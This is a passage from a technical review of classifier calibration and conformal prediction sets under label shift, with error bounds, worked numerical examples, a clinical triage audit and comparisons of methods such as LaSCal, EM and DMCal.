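If both the source shares and the weights converge to their true values, the corrected probabilities do too. But the proof requires every class to occur in the target. Suppose three classes are equally common in the source, and class A disappears from the target while B and C rise to one half each. The nonzero weights are equal, so $\kappa=1$. In a bin with true source shares of 98% A, 1% B and 1% C, a sample might contain 98% A, 2% B and no C. The source error is 0.02, but the corrected shares are 100% B instead of half B and half C. The error after correction is therefore 1, while the theorem's bound would be 0.04.

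### The bound for the two-score detector

With 1,000 examples in each of two bins and 90% confidence, Theorem 3 limits the source error to about 0.094. The calibration term multiplies this by 38, which gives about 3.6. The error can't exceed 2, so the bound provides no information.

The number of examples needed grows with $\kappa^2$. To reduce the calibration term to 0.1 with two bins, the developer would need about 3,500 examples per bin if $\kappa=1$, about 56,000 if $\kappa=4$, and about 1.3 million for this detector.

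The typical error is far smaller. The share of positives in the "high" bin has a standard error of about 0.013, or about 0.011 after the correction. Gupta and Ramdas's bound would not change the conclusion. It limits the source error in the probability of a positive to 0.043, compared with 0.047 from Theorem 3, so the bound is so large because of the factor $2\kappa$.

The weight term is also large, at about 1.4. The estimate from unlabelled data in the previous section had a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points, and an error of that size changes each weight by about 0.07. Much of the error is real here, because an error of that size would move the corrected probability for "high" from 0.174 to about 0.05 or 0.27, depending on its direction. Errors in the estimated class frequencies therefore matter much more for this detector than sampling errors within the bins.

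An experiment by Podkopaev and Ramdas shows a similar gap between the bound and actual performance. They predicted whether a white wine was good, meaning rated at least 7 out of 10. Good wines made up 20% of the source and 50% of the target, so $\kappa=4$. They used ten equal-count bins and at most about 1,350 calibration examples, so the calibration term at 90% confidence is at least 2.4, which again provides no information. Yet in all four random splits of the data, the corrected probabilities were close to the diagonal of the reliability diagram, and estimated weights did almost as well as the true ones. The uncorrected probabilities were poorly calibrated.

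### Where the worst case lies

The factor $\kappa$ describes the most sensitive point of the correction. For two classes, a small error in a source probability $s$ grows or shrinks by the slope of the correction:

$$\frac{w(1)\,w(0)}{\bigl(w(1)s+w(0)(1-s)\bigr)^2}$$

The slope never exceeds $\kappa$, so with two classes the additional factor of 2 in the calibration term is unnecessary. When positives become rarer, the slope approaches $\kappa$ only for source probabilities close to 1. This table shows the effect of moving from 50% to 5% positives with 1,000 examples in the bin:

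| Source probability | Standard error | Slope | Target probability | Standard error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.013 | 0.08 | 0.013 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| 0.8 | 0.013 | 0.90 | 0.174 | 0.011 |
| 0.95 | 0.007 | 5.3 | 0.5 | 0.036 |
| 0.99 | 0.003 | 13.7 | 0.839 | 0.043 |

In the last row, the bin contains about 990 positives and 10 negatives. After the correction, each negative counts 19 times as much as a positive, so a few more or fewer negatives change the corrected estimate a lot. The theorem combines the large slope in such bins with the large sampling error of bins near 0.5, but no bin has both.

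Bins with source probabilities near 1 also become rare in the target, because most of their cases are positives. The proof of Theorem 4 contains a tighter bound that accounts for this by dividing by the bin's own average weight, $q(m)/p(m)$, instead of the smallest weight. For the "high" bin, the average weight is 0.46, and the calibration term falls from 3.6 to about 0.8. Averaging over all target cases removes $\kappa$, since each bin then counts in proportion to $q(m)$. The average target error is at most twice the largest weight times the average source error, which for this detector is 3.8 times the average source error instead of 38 times.

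With two classes and known weights, a developer can get a much more useful guarantee by correcting the endpoints of a confidence interval. Theorem 3 bounds the source probability of the "high" bin between 0.753 and 0.847. Because the correction preserves order, applying it to these endpoints bounds the target probability between 0.14 and 0.23, with the same 90% confidence and no further assumptions.

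The interval remains wide for a bin with 990 positives out of 1,000. Theorem 3 gives a target probability between 0.47 and 1. Gupta and colleagues prove a bound that adapts to the variance $\hat V_m$ of the labels in the bin:

$$|\hat\pi_m-\pi_m|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\hat V_m\ln(3M/\alpha)}{N_m}}+\frac{3\ln(3M/\alpha)}{N_m}$$

Here $\pi_m$ is the probability of a positive. The variance is small when nearly all labels agree, so this bound is tighter where the correction is most sensitive. It raises the interval's lower end from 0.47 to 0.62. An exact binomial interval, which also makes no assumption about the data, gives 0.74 to 0.92.

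For rare classes, then, Theorem 4 mainly guarantees that the method converges, and $\kappa$ indicates how sensitive the correction can be. The intervals are more useful for judging the error in a particular bin.

If positives become more common, the sensitive region is near 0, which is harder to avoid. Suppose the detector was calibrated at 5% positives and moves to a population with 50%. The "low" score, which 77% of source cases get, has a source probability of 0.013. With 1,000 examples in that bin, the standard error of the estimated probability is only 0.004. After the correction, the standard error is about 0.045, and the true target probability is 0.2. Half of all target cases get this score.

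Reweighting also increases the error bound under covariate shift, and by more. Gupta and colleagues prove a bound for binning with known input weights that grows with the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest possible weight. A ratio of 19 would multiply the bound by 361, up to a constant factor. Under label shift, the developer also has to estimate only one weight per class, rather than one for every possible input.

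### The cost of many classes

Theorem 3 concerns canonical calibration, which requires the whole vector of class probabilities to be right, so the bins must divide the space of all such vectors. This space grows quickly with the number of classes. If a classifier rounds its probabilities to tenths that sum to one, it has 11 possible outputs with two classes, 66 with three and 92,378 with ten. With ten classes, putting 1,000 examples in each bin would take about 92 million examples. The source bound at 90% confidence would still be about 0.20, roughly twice the bound for the two-score detector, because the logarithm contains both $M$ and $2^K$.

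One option is to calibrate each class separately, with bins based only on that class's predicted probability. This needs far fewer bins, but under label shift the developer still has to count every class in each bin. Suppose classes A, B and C are equally common in the source, and in the target A stays at one third, B rises to 60% and C falls to about 7%. In one bin, half the source examples are A and half are C. If the developer treats the problem as "A or not A", the weights for "A" and "not A" are both 1, and the estimated probability of A stays at 0.5. The correct weights are 1 for A and 0.2 for C, which give 0.83. The two-class problem no longer satisfies label shift because the mix of classes within "not A" has changed.

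EM works well in practice for estimating the weights, but its proof of convergence assumes canonical calibration. Podkopaev and Ramdas call this somewhat circular, because canonical calibration is itself hard to guarantee. In all their simulations, they used the soft version of black-box shift estimation, which does not need calibrated probabilities.

### Newer guarantees

Sun and colleagues' two-stage method applies the same correction with weights from target labels. They bound the average squared error instead of the error in each bin. On the source distribution, with $M$ bins and $n$ examples, the calibration error is of order $M/n$, ignoring logarithmic factors, and the sharpness error is of order $1/M^2$. Balancing the two requires $M$ to grow like $n^{1/3}$, which suggests about ten bins for 1,000 examples. In simulations without label shift, both errors changed at close to the predicted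 rates.

This result is not fully distribution-free because it assumes that the true probability never falls as the score rises and does not change too quickly where scores are rare.

Other recent work changes the measure of calibration, so that methods without fixed bins can have guarantees too. Rossellini and colleagues propose the cutoff calibration error:

$$\sup_I\,\Bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-h(X))\,\mathbf 1\{h(X)\in I\}\bigr]\Bigr|$$

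Here $I$ ranges over all intervals of probabilities, and the indicator $\mathbf 1$ counts only cases whose prediction falls inside $I$. The measure is never larger than the ECE, but a small value still ensures that decisions based on a probability threshold are nearly as good as any the developer could get by transforming the predictions without changing their order.

For isotonic regression, this error is provably at most $(30+2\sqrt{2\ln(2/\delta)})/\sqrt n$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 with 90% confidence takes about 122,000 examples under this bound. Platt scaling has no such guarantee and can stay miscalibrated even with unlimited data. These results assume that the calibration set and deployment have the same distribution, so they do not cover label shift.

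Two papers from 2026 also propose calibration measures that developers can estimate reliably from finite samples and that support good decisions. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* uses soft bins, and *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* introduces rankECE.

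## Prediction sets under label shift

With more than a few classes, guaranteeing calibrated probabilities takes an enormous calibration set. A developer can instead output a prediction set, a list of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The standard method, split conformal prediction, works with any classifier:

1. Choose a score $s(x,y)$ that is higher the worse label $y$ fits input $x$, such as one minus the predicted probability of $y$.
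2. Compute the score of the true label for each of the $n$ calibration examples.
3. Sort these scores and take the one in position $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ as the threshold. For 90% coverage, $\alpha=0.1$.
4. For a new input, output every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the new case comes from the same distribution as the calibration examples, the score of its true label is equally likely to have any rank among all $n+1$ scores. The set therefore contains the true label with probability at least $1-\alpha$ and, if there are no ties, at most $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$. These bounds hold for any classifier, but a bad one gives large sets.

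Coverage averages over all cases, whereas calibration concerns the cases that get a particular output. Suppose the developer of the two-score detector asks for 75% coverage. The true label has a score of 0.2 in 80% of the calibration examples and 0.8 in the rest, so the threshold is 0.2. The detector then outputs {positive} for "high" and {negative} for "low". These sets are right 80% of the time, both in calibration and in deployment, where 5% of cases are positive. But in deployment, {positive} is right in only 17.4% of the cases that get it, and {negative} in 98.7%.

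If the developer asks for 90% coverage instead, the threshold rises to 0.8 and every set contains both labels, so the sets are valid but useless. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore suggest that calibrated probabilities may be more useful when there are two classes, and prediction sets may be more useful when there are many.

### How label shift lowers coverage

The two-score detector keeps its coverage because it makes equally many mistakes in both classes. Most classifiers don't. Suppose a 90% set misses 2% of class A and 18% of class B, and the calibration set is balanced. Label shift leaves these two rates unchanged, but it changes how much each one counts. If B makes up 95% of cases in deployment, coverage falls to

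$$0.05\times0.98+0.95\times0.82=82.8\%$$

If A makes up 95% instead, coverage rises to 97.2%, and the sets are probably larger than they need to be.

Coverage cannot fall below that of the worst-covered class, but a rare class may have very low coverage. Prediction sets with 90% coverage on the source could miss every example of a class that makes up 10% of it. If that class grew to half of all cases, coverage would be 50%. If a classifier separates the classes almost perfectly, there are few misses, so label shift does little harm.

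### Weighting the threshold

Podkopaev and Ramdas repair the threshold with the class weights $w(y)$. Each calibration score counts in proportion to the weight of its class, so the weighted scores resemble a sample from the target. To decide whether to include label $y$, the developer uses the threshold

$$\tau(y)=\text{the }(1-\alpha)\text{-quantile of}\quad \frac{\sum_{i=1}^n w(Y_i)\,\delta_{r_i}+w(y)\,\delta_{1}}{\sum_{i=1}^n w(Y_i)+w(y)}$$

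Here $r_i$ is the score of calibration example $i$, and $\delta_r$ is a unit of mass at score $r$. The last term stands for the new case, whose score is unknown, so the formula places it at the maximum score of 1. If the true weights are known, coverage in the target is at least $1-\alpha$ for any number of calibration examples.

The last term matters when the calibration set is small and a class has become much more common. With 100 calibration examples and $\alpha=0.1$, this term alone is more than a tenth of the total mass for any class that is more than about 11 times as common as before. The threshold for that class is then 1, so every prediction set includes it.

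With estimated weights, coverage is guaranteed to reach at least $1-\alpha$ only in the limit, if the estimates converge to the true weights and the quantile does not jump at exactly $1-\alpha$. For example, suppose that with the true weights, exactly 90% of the mass lies at scores up to 0.4 and the next score is 0.7. The threshold for 90% coverage is 0.4, but tiny errors in the estimated weights could move it to 0.7, however much data went into the estimate. Podkopaev and Ramdas expect such coincidences to be rare in practice.

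The method was tested on white wines with three quality ratings, with the class frequencies changed from 10%, 40% and 50% to 40%, 50% and 10%. Unweighted prediction sets fell clearly short of the intended coverage. Using the true weights restored coverage almost exactly, and using weights estimated by black-box shift estimation did slightly worse.

### A separate threshold for each class

The other repair, label-conditional (or Mondrian) conformal prediction, needs no weights. The developer computes a separate threshold from the calibration scores of each class and uses it to decide whether to include that class in the prediction set. The resulting sets cover each class with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Overall coverage is an average of these per-class coverages, weighted by class frequency, so it is also at least $1-\alpha$ for any class frequencies, even unknown ones.

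The example with classes A and B shows how the two repairs differ. Suppose that raising the threshold to restore coverage at 95% B reduces the misses to 0.5% of A and 10.5% of B:

| Threshold | Coverage of A | Coverage of B | Overall at 50% B | Overall at 95% B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for all classes, unweighted | 98% | 82% | 90% | 82.8% |
| One for all classes, weighted for 95% B | 99.5% | 89.5% | 94.5% | 90% |
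| One per class | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The weighted threshold is correct only for the class frequencies used to compute it. It corrects average coverage but does not give each class the same coverage.

Separate thresholds need enough examples of every class. With $n_y$ examples of class $y$, the threshold is the score in position $\lceil(n_y+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$. If the class has too few examples, that position does not exist, and the method includes the class in every set. This happens with eight or fewer examples for 90% coverage and 98 or fewer for 99%. Even above the minimum, rounding the position up can push a small class's expected coverage above the target. With 18 examples and a 90% target, the threshold is the highest of the 18 scores, so without ties the expected coverage is 18/19, or 94.7%. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction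 Sets under Distribution Shift*, give an upper limit on coverage of $1-\alpha+1/(n_y+1)$, so the possible excess shrinks as the number of examples grows.

Using a separate threshold for each class can also make the sets larger, because the method must also reach the target coverage on difficult classes. Han and colleagues calibrated a 345-class image classifier on sketches and applied it to photographs. The average set had 4.9 labels with a single threshold and 13.9 with a threshold per class. Podkopaev and Ramdas compared separate thresholds with weighting in a simulation with three overlapping classes. With about 350 calibration examples, separate thresholds gave larger sets than the true weights when the class frequencies stayed the same, but sets of about the same size after a shift. With only about 100, separate thresholds gave larger sets after the shift too.

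Separate thresholds therefore work better when every class has plenty of calibration examples, when the deployment frequencies are unknown or keep changing, or when missing a rare class would have serious consequences. Weighting works better when there are many classes with few examples each and the weights are reliable. Both methods fail if the distribution of inputs within a class changes.

Gazin, Heller and colleagues (2025), in *Powerful batch conformal prediction for classification*, extend separate thresholds to batches, such as the five digits of a handwritten postal code. They compute a p-value for each digit and candidate label:

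$$\frac{1+\#\{\text{calibration examples of class }y\text{ with a score}\ge s(x,y)\}}{n_y+1}$$

Keeping the labels with a p-value above $\alpha$ gives the same sets as before. The simplest way to cover all five digits at once is to use $\alpha/5$ for each digit. Gazin and colleagues instead combine the p-values with a test that also counts several moderately small p-values as evidence against a code. In one example at 95% coverage, this reduced the list of plausible codes from eight to six. The combined sets are never larger than the simple ones, and they remain valid under any class frequencies if the p-values are computed per class. They also give bounds on how many cases of each class a batch contains, for instance when counting animals in photographs.

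### Carrying uncertain weights into the guarantee

Weights estimated from small samples can reduce coverage even if they are right on average. Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, simulated this with 100 labelled source examples and 100 unlabelled target cases. Coverage often fell well below the intended 90% with estimated weights but centred on 90% with true weights.

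Si, Park and colleagues (2023), in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift*, account for this uncertainty. They also aim for a stronger kind of guarantee, called probably approximately correct (PAC). The ordinary conformal guarantee averages over possible calibration sets, and with 1,000 examples roughly half of these sets give a coverage slightly below 90%. A PAC guarantee limits how often this happens:

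$$P_{\text{data}}\Bigl[\,P_q\bigl(Y\in C(X)\bigr)\ge1-\varepsilon\,\Bigr]\ge1-\delta$$

The inner probability is the coverage in the target, and the outer one is over the source and target samples used to build the sets. The method has three steps:

1. Compute an exact binomial confidence interval for every entry of the confusion matrix and for the share of target cases with each predicted class.
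2. Solve the equations of black-box shift estimation by Gaussian elimination, using intervals instead of numbers. This gives an interval for each class weight.
3. Choose a threshold that is valid for all weights within these intervals.

The proof makes the same assumptions as the one for black-box shift estimation. The intervals for the diagonal entries of the confusion matrix must also stay above zero during the elimination, which rules out classifiers that are inaccurate on some class.

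Si and colleagues tested the method on chest X-rays, a heart-disease survey, news articles and two image datasets, with 100 repetitions each. It met the guarantee every time, unlike methods that ignored label shift or corrected for it but treated the estimated weights as exact. A simpler conservative method also met the guarantee but usually gave larger sets, though the sizes were similar when the shift was small and data were limited.

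The weight intervals can be very wide. For the two-score detector with 1,000 calibration examples and 1,000 unlabelled cases, the 95% intervals correspond to a frequency of positives between 0% and about 21%. An ordinary interval based on the standard error would have an upper limit of about 12%. The method's intervals are wider because they allow for errors in all the entries of the confusion matrix at once, in the most harmful directions.

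Gaussian elimination widens them further because the same uncertain entry appears in several steps, and each step assumes the worst about it independently. Li, Han and Ma avoid this by keeping every set of non-negative weights that satisfies

$$\overline{C}\,w\ge\underline{q}\quad\text{and}\quad\underline{C}\,w\le\overline{q}$$

where bars below and above mark the lower and upper ends of the intervals for the confusion matrix $C$ and for the shares of predicted classes, here written $q$. Linear programming then finds the smallest and largest possible value of each weight. They prove that the resulting intervals are never wider than those from elimination. For the two-score detector the difference is small, but on synthetic data with 200 or more classes, elimination gave intervals about 1,900 times as wide on average.

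Using the highest threshold required by any of the remaining weights gives coverage of at least $1-\alpha-\delta$ for any sample size, where $\delta$ is the probability that the true weights lie outside the region. This guarantee holds on average, like that of ordinary conformal prediction, but does not require known weights. On a dataset of news articles with images, estimated weights gave less than 90% coverage under the most extreme shifts, while all the methods that accounted for uncertainty stayed above 90%. Of these methods, the one with the smallest sets approximated the highest threshold by random sampling, so the proof does not cover its results.

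### Intervals for numerical labels

Label shift can also affect numerical labels, for which the prediction set is an interval and the class weight becomes a function of the label's value. In drug discovery, for example, training data often contain more highly active compounds than the library the model has to search. *Conformal Prediction for Molecular Properties under Label Shift* (2026) found that standard conformal intervals lost coverage under such a shift. Weighting the threshold restored coverage, whether the weights came from black-box shift estimation, regularised estimation or maximum likelihood.

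Choi (2026), in *Conformal Bayes under Label Shift*, asks whether the model's predictions should be corrected as well as the threshold. Conformal Bayes uses a Bayesian model, which predicts a distribution for each label, and scores a label by the negative logarithm of its predicted density. Choi compares two corrections, both used with a weighted threshold. Post-hoc calibration multiplies the predicted density by the weight function and rescales it, as prior correction does. In-training adaptation instead changes the distribution of the model's parameters.

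In simulations where the weight was proportional to $e^{\beta y}$ with a known $\beta$, coverage depended on whether the threshold was weighted, while the predictions determined the interval width. With 5 input features, 2,000 training examples and the strongest shift ($\beta=0.6$), coverage fell to 83.9% with an unweighted threshold but stayed at 90% with every weighted threshold. Post-hoc calibration gave the narrowest intervals.

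With 50 features and only 50 training examples, post-hoc calibration gave the widest intervals, averaging 11.5, while in-training adaptation averaged 6.6, or 43% less. Post-hoc calibration shifts each prediction by $\beta$ times its predicted variance. The model was so uncertain that this variance averaged about 6.4, although the label noise had a variance of only 1, so the correction overshot. Weighting the threshold without shifting the predictions gave nearly the same width as in-training adaptation. The 43% difference therefore comes mostly from the overshooting correction, and a developer with few training examples may do about as well by correcting only the threshold as by adapting during training.

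### Triage with too few positive labels

*A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines a system that uses prediction sets to decide which patients with lung cancer a doctor needs to see. The event being predicted is death within two years. The system releases a patient without review if the set is {no event}, flags the patient as urgent if it is {event}, and otherwise leaves the decision to a doctor. The researchers trained the models on one group of patients and applied them to another group of 123, of whom 28 (22.8%) died.

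The audit divides the labelled target patients into three separate groups, so that no label both adjusts the system and evaluates it:

- 31 patients to fit an intercept that matches the average prediction to the observed death rate
- 31 patients to set the conformal thresholds
- 61 patients to count who is released and who is reviewed

Averaged over 200 random divisions, a model based on clinical data gave these results at 90% coverage:

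| Method | Patients reviewed | Deaths among patients released without review, as a share of all deaths |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold, no intercept correction | 100% | 0% |
| One threshold, with intercept correction | 42.5% | 39.0% |
| One threshold per class | 95.6% | 1.7% |

The intercept correction appears to save more than half of the reviews, and overall coverage barely changed, from 91.7% to 91.0%. But coverage of the patients who died fell from 100% to 61.0%. The survivors are the majority, so they largely determine a shared threshold. Lowering every predicted risk makes "no event" fit the survivors better, so the threshold falls. It also makes "event" fit the patients who died worse, so with the lower threshold, more sets leave out "event". Separate thresholds for each class avoid this problem because adding a constant to every log-odds does not change the order of the scores within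 a class.

When overall coverage is $1-\alpha$, coverage for a class with frequency $\pi$ can be as low as $1-\alpha/\pi$. With 90% overall coverage and a death rate of 22.8%, coverage among patients who died can be as low as 56.1%.

With separate thresholds, almost every patient needed review because there were too few deaths to set a threshold. A group of 31 patients contains about seven deaths on average. In 77% of divisions it contained eight or fewer, so every prediction set had to include "event". When the group was increased to 61 patients, only 1% of divisions had that few deaths, but 85% of patients still needed review, and only 31 patients were left for evaluation.

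A weighted threshold did no better. With the clinical model, it sent every patient to review, and with a model based on image features it released 84.5% of the patients who died. The weighted threshold depends on label shift holding between the two groups of patients, which the audit does not assume. With only 28 deaths, the exact percentages are uncertain, and the random divisions all reuse the same patients.

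## Measuring calibration error at the deployment frequencies

The most common measure of calibration, top-label ECE, can miss label-shift error completely. The two-score detector has a confidence of 0.8 in every prediction and is 80% accurate at any class frequencies, so its top-label ECE is always zero.

At 5% positives, however, its "positive" predictions make up 23% of cases and are overconfident by 0.626, while its "negative" predictions make up the other 77% and are underconfident by 0.187. Each group contributes 0.144 to the error, but with opposite signs, so the two cancel when they share a bin. Class-probability ECE puts them in separate bins and gives 0.288.

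With more than two classes, errors can cancel in the same way. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) gives an example in which the most confident bin had a gap of about 0.01 overall but about 0.05 for predictions of one class. The paper recommends grouping predictions by predicted class as well as by confidence. For the two-score detector, this grouping gives 0.288 again.

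Other measures respond to the shift in different ways:

| Measure | Calibration set (50% positives) | Deployment (5%), uncorrected | Deployment (5%), corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-label ECE | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class-probability ECE | 0 | 0.288 | 0 |
| Mean prediction minus true frequency | 0 | 0.288 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.043 |
| Log loss | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.16 |

Log loss is the average of $-\log$ of the probability that the model gave to the true label. Like the Brier score, it is the same in deployment as on the calibration set, because the detector gives the true label a probability of 0.8 in 80% of cases whatever the class frequencies. A developer who only monitors these scores for changes will therefore miss the problem, but can find it by comparing them with the scores of a simple alternative. Predicting 5% for every case would give a Brier score of 0.048 and a log loss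 of 0.20, both far better than the uncorrected detector's.

Comparing the mean prediction with the true frequency is the easiest check because it doesn't require labels for individual cases. But it can miss errors that cancel out in the average.

### Estimating the error without deployment labels

Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels*, showed how to estimate calibration error from labelled source data and unlabelled target data. For each class, the method works as follows:

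1. Estimate the class weight $\hat w(c)$, for example with regularised estimation.
2. Sort the target cases into bins by their predicted probability of class $c$.
3. Estimate how often class $c$ occurs among the target cases in each bin $B$:

$$\hat q(c\mid B)=\frac{\hat w(c)\times\text{share of source examples that are in class }c\text{ and bin }B}{\text{share of target cases that are in bin }B}$$

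4. Average the gap between this frequency and the predicted probability over all target cases. The gap can be absolute or squared.

In the two-score detector's calibration set, 40% of all examples are positives with a "high" score. Multiplying this by the weight of 0.1 gives 4%, and dividing by the 23% of target cases that get a "high" score gives an estimated positive rate of 0.174 for that score. The same steps give 0.013 for the "low" score, so the estimated ECE is 0.288.

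The accuracy of the estimate is limited by the accuracy of the class weights. Since all of this detector's gaps have the same sign, the estimated ECE is the mean prediction, 0.338, minus the estimated frequency of positives. With 1,000 examples in each sample, that frequency had a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points, so the estimated ECE would range from about 0.25 to 0.32 within one standard error. The bins add information when some predictions are too high and others too low, as happens when the model was already miscalibrated in the source.

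The estimate converges to the true error as both samples grow, under four assumptions. Label shift must hold, every class in the target must occur in the source, and the estimated weights must converge to the true ones. The bins must also narrow as the data grow, but slowly enough that the number of examples in each bin keeps growing.

In *LaSCal*, Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2024) tested the estimator on images of lymph nodes that may contain breast cancer. The source had five negatives for every positive, and the target ranged from the same ratio to four positives for every negative. The estimates stayed close to the error measured with labels, but varied more as the shift grew. The estimator overstated the error with 1,000 samples and needed about 4,000 to be accurate. The 2023 paper compared four ways of estimating the weights for a classifier with 100 classes, and regularised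 estimation gave the most accurate results.

### Tuning a temperature against the estimate

LaSCal turns the estimator into a calibration method. It chooses the temperature that minimises the estimated error on the unlabelled target data. In the main experiments, common classes dominated the source of the two CIFAR image datasets, and every target had equal class frequencies. The table shows the squared error, summed over classes, multiplied by 100 and averaged over four neural networks:

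| Data | Uncalibrated | Temperature scaling on the source | EM with bias-corrected temperature scaling | LaSCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.62 | 4.88 | 4.39 | 4.63 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.47 | 28.54 | 26.43 | 5.87 |
| Amazon reviews | 19.19 | 6.10 | 3.05 | 3.38 |
| iWildCam (animal photos) | 19.36 | 17.33 | 19.31 | 14.71 |

EM did slightly better on two of the four datasets. On iWildCam, a method designed for covariate shift, TransCal, matched LaSCal with 14.67.

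The large gain on CIFAR-100 is harder to interpret. LaSCal's temperature there was much higher than the other methods', which Popordanoska and colleagues suspect is due to the optimisation. High temperatures make predictions more uniform, and calibration error does not penalise the loss of detail. On a target with equal class frequencies, predictions that give every class the same probability would be perfectly calibrated. A Brier score or log loss would show whether the predictions had become less informative.

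The ranking of methods also depends on the error measure. For one of the networks trained on Amazon reviews, EM had a lower class-by-class error than LaSCal (2.13 against 2.72), but LaSCal had a lower top-label ECE (2.78% against 3.48%).

For the two-score detector, LaSCal would leave the scores unchanged, because the temperature that minimises the squared error is again exactly 1. Minimising the absolute error would be worse. It would select a temperature of about 0.32, which lowers the ECE from 0.288 to 0.187 by making "low" exactly right, but raises "high" to 0.987 when the true probability is 0.174. LaSCal already has to estimate the class weights, and using them for prior correction would remove the whole error.

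### Converting between calibration, frequencies and accuracy

Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, proves that, with two classes, a perfect solution to any one of three problems solves the other two. The problems are calibrating a classifier for an unlabelled dataset, estimating the dataset's class frequencies (quantification) and predicting the classifier's accuracy on it. The conversions are simple:

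- **Calibration to frequencies:** average the calibrated probabilities.
- **Calibration to accuracy:** split the cases by predicted class, calibrate each group separately and average the probability that the prediction is right.
- **Frequencies to calibration:** group the cases by score and use the frequency of positives in each group as its probability.
- **Accuracy to frequencies:** split the cases by predicted class. Accuracy among predicted positives is their share of positives, and accuracy among predicted negatives is one minus theirs.

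The two-score detector predicts positive for 23% of cases and is correct on 17.4% of those, so true positives make up 4% of all cases. It is correct on 98.7% of the rest, so missed positives make up another 1%, and 5% of all cases are positive.

The proofs assume a perfect method that works on any group of cases, including groups selected by score. Selecting by score can violate the assumptions of real methods. Suppose a developer fitted black-box shift estimation on the whole calibration set, then applied it only to the deployment cases that scored "high". All of these cases score "high", so the estimated share of positives would be $(1-0.2)/0.6=133\%$, when the true share is 17.4%. The method assumes that 20% of negatives score "high", but in this group all of them do.

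Moreo tested practical versions of the conversions on ten datasets with four types of classifier. Each test sample had 250 cases, with the frequency of positives drawn at random between 0 and 100%. Among 16 calibration methods, the average ranks were 5.48 for EM with bias-corrected temperature scaling, 5.71 for plain EM, 7.11 for LaSCal and 9.75 for Platt scaling on the source. The best direct conversion of a quantification method ranked 8.79 on average.

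A new method, DMCal, did much better, with an average rank of 5.77. It makes one histogram of scores for source positives and one for source negatives, then finds the mixture of the two that best matches the target's histogram. The share of positives in each bin of this mixture, after some smoothing, becomes the calibrated probability. DMCal is therefore close to reweighted binning but estimates the class frequencies differently.

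EM sometimes failed badly when the source probabilities were poor. With a naive Bayes classifier, a simple model known for poor calibration, EM's squared ECE on one dataset was 0.35, compared with 0.11 for LaSCal. Applying LaSCal before EM did not combine their strengths and often made EM unstable. Moreo suggests this is probably because EM needs probabilities calibrated for the source, whereas LaSCal calibrates them for the target.

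Specialised methods remained best at the other two tasks. LaSCal estimated class frequencies poorly, ranking 8.14 on average among 13 methods. The two-score detector shows one way this can happen, since LaSCal leaves the detector's average prediction at 33.8% when only 5% of cases are positive. LaSCal also ranked lower among the calibration methods when Moreo used the Brier score instead of ECE.

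### Why ECE rises on resampled data

Researchers usually simulate label shift by resampling a labelled test set to new class frequencies. Resampling can raise the measured ECE even if the class frequencies stay the same. In a finite sample, the observed accuracy in each bin differs from its true value by chance. ECE takes the absolute value of each bin's gap between confidence and accuracy, so chance differences in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling.

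On 1,000 new cases from a population that is half positive, the two-score detector would have an average measured ECE of about 0.014, although its true ECE is zero. With 100 cases, the average would be about 0.045. Drawing 1,000 cases with replacement from the 1,000-case test set adds a second round of random error, which raises the average to about 0.020.

Iqbal and colleagues found that resampling without any shift raised top-label ECE by 0.05 to 1.4 percentage points. They therefore drew a control sample with the same procedure at the original class frequencies and subtracted its ECE:

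$$\text{effect of shift}=\mathrm{ECE}(\text{shifted sample})-\mathrm{ECE}(\text{no-shift control})$$

If the bias is the same in both samples, the control removes it. But *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the bias grows as the true calibration error falls. If a bin has a large true gap, chance is about as likely to reduce the measured gap as to increase it. When the shift causes a large error, subtracting the control can therefore remove too much and slightly understate the shift's effect.

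*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) points out that the bias can also differ between models and so distort comparisons. It proposes estimating the bias and subtracting it. For ordinary ECE, this means simulating new random frequencies in each bin, calculating the ECE each time, finding how much the simulated values exceed the measured ECE on average, and subtracting that amount from the measured ECE. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) recommends such corrected estimates for testing whether a model is calibrated, because tests using uncorrected estimates reject well-calibrated models too often. The corrected estimates can be slightly negative.

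With 250 cases spread over all 15 bins, sampling noise alone would give a perfectly calibrated classifier an average squared ECE of about 0.010. The best methods in Moreo's comparison scored between 0.006 and 0.010 on many of the datasets, so small differences between them are weak evidence of which is better calibrated.

The Brier score and log loss don't have this bias because they are averages over individual cases. But log loss becomes infinite if a model gives the correct answer a probability of zero, as the commercial model Jev sometimes did. Iqbal and colleagues replaced zeros with $10^{-12}$, but each such case still adds 27.6 to the sum, so these few cases dominate the average.

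### Scoring a model over a range of class frequencies

Often nobody knows the exact deployment frequency, but experts can give a plausible range. Flores and colleagues propose scoring a model by its average performance over that range, from $a$ to $b$, with the weight spread evenly over the log-odds of the frequency. If the range runs from one in 10,000 to one in 100, for example, about half the weight goes to frequencies below one in 1,000.

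Suppose false alarms and missed cases are equally harmful. First convert each score to $u$, the probability it would have if half of all cases were positive. Then limit $u$ to the interval from $1-b$ to $1-a$ and call the result $\bar u$. The average accuracy over the range is

$$\frac{1}{\operatorname{logit}(b)-\operatorname{logit}(a)}\left(\mathbb E\left[\log\frac{\bar u}{1-b}\,\middle|\,Y=1\right]+\mathbb E\left[\log\frac{1-\bar u}{a}\,\middle|\,Y=0\right]\right)$$

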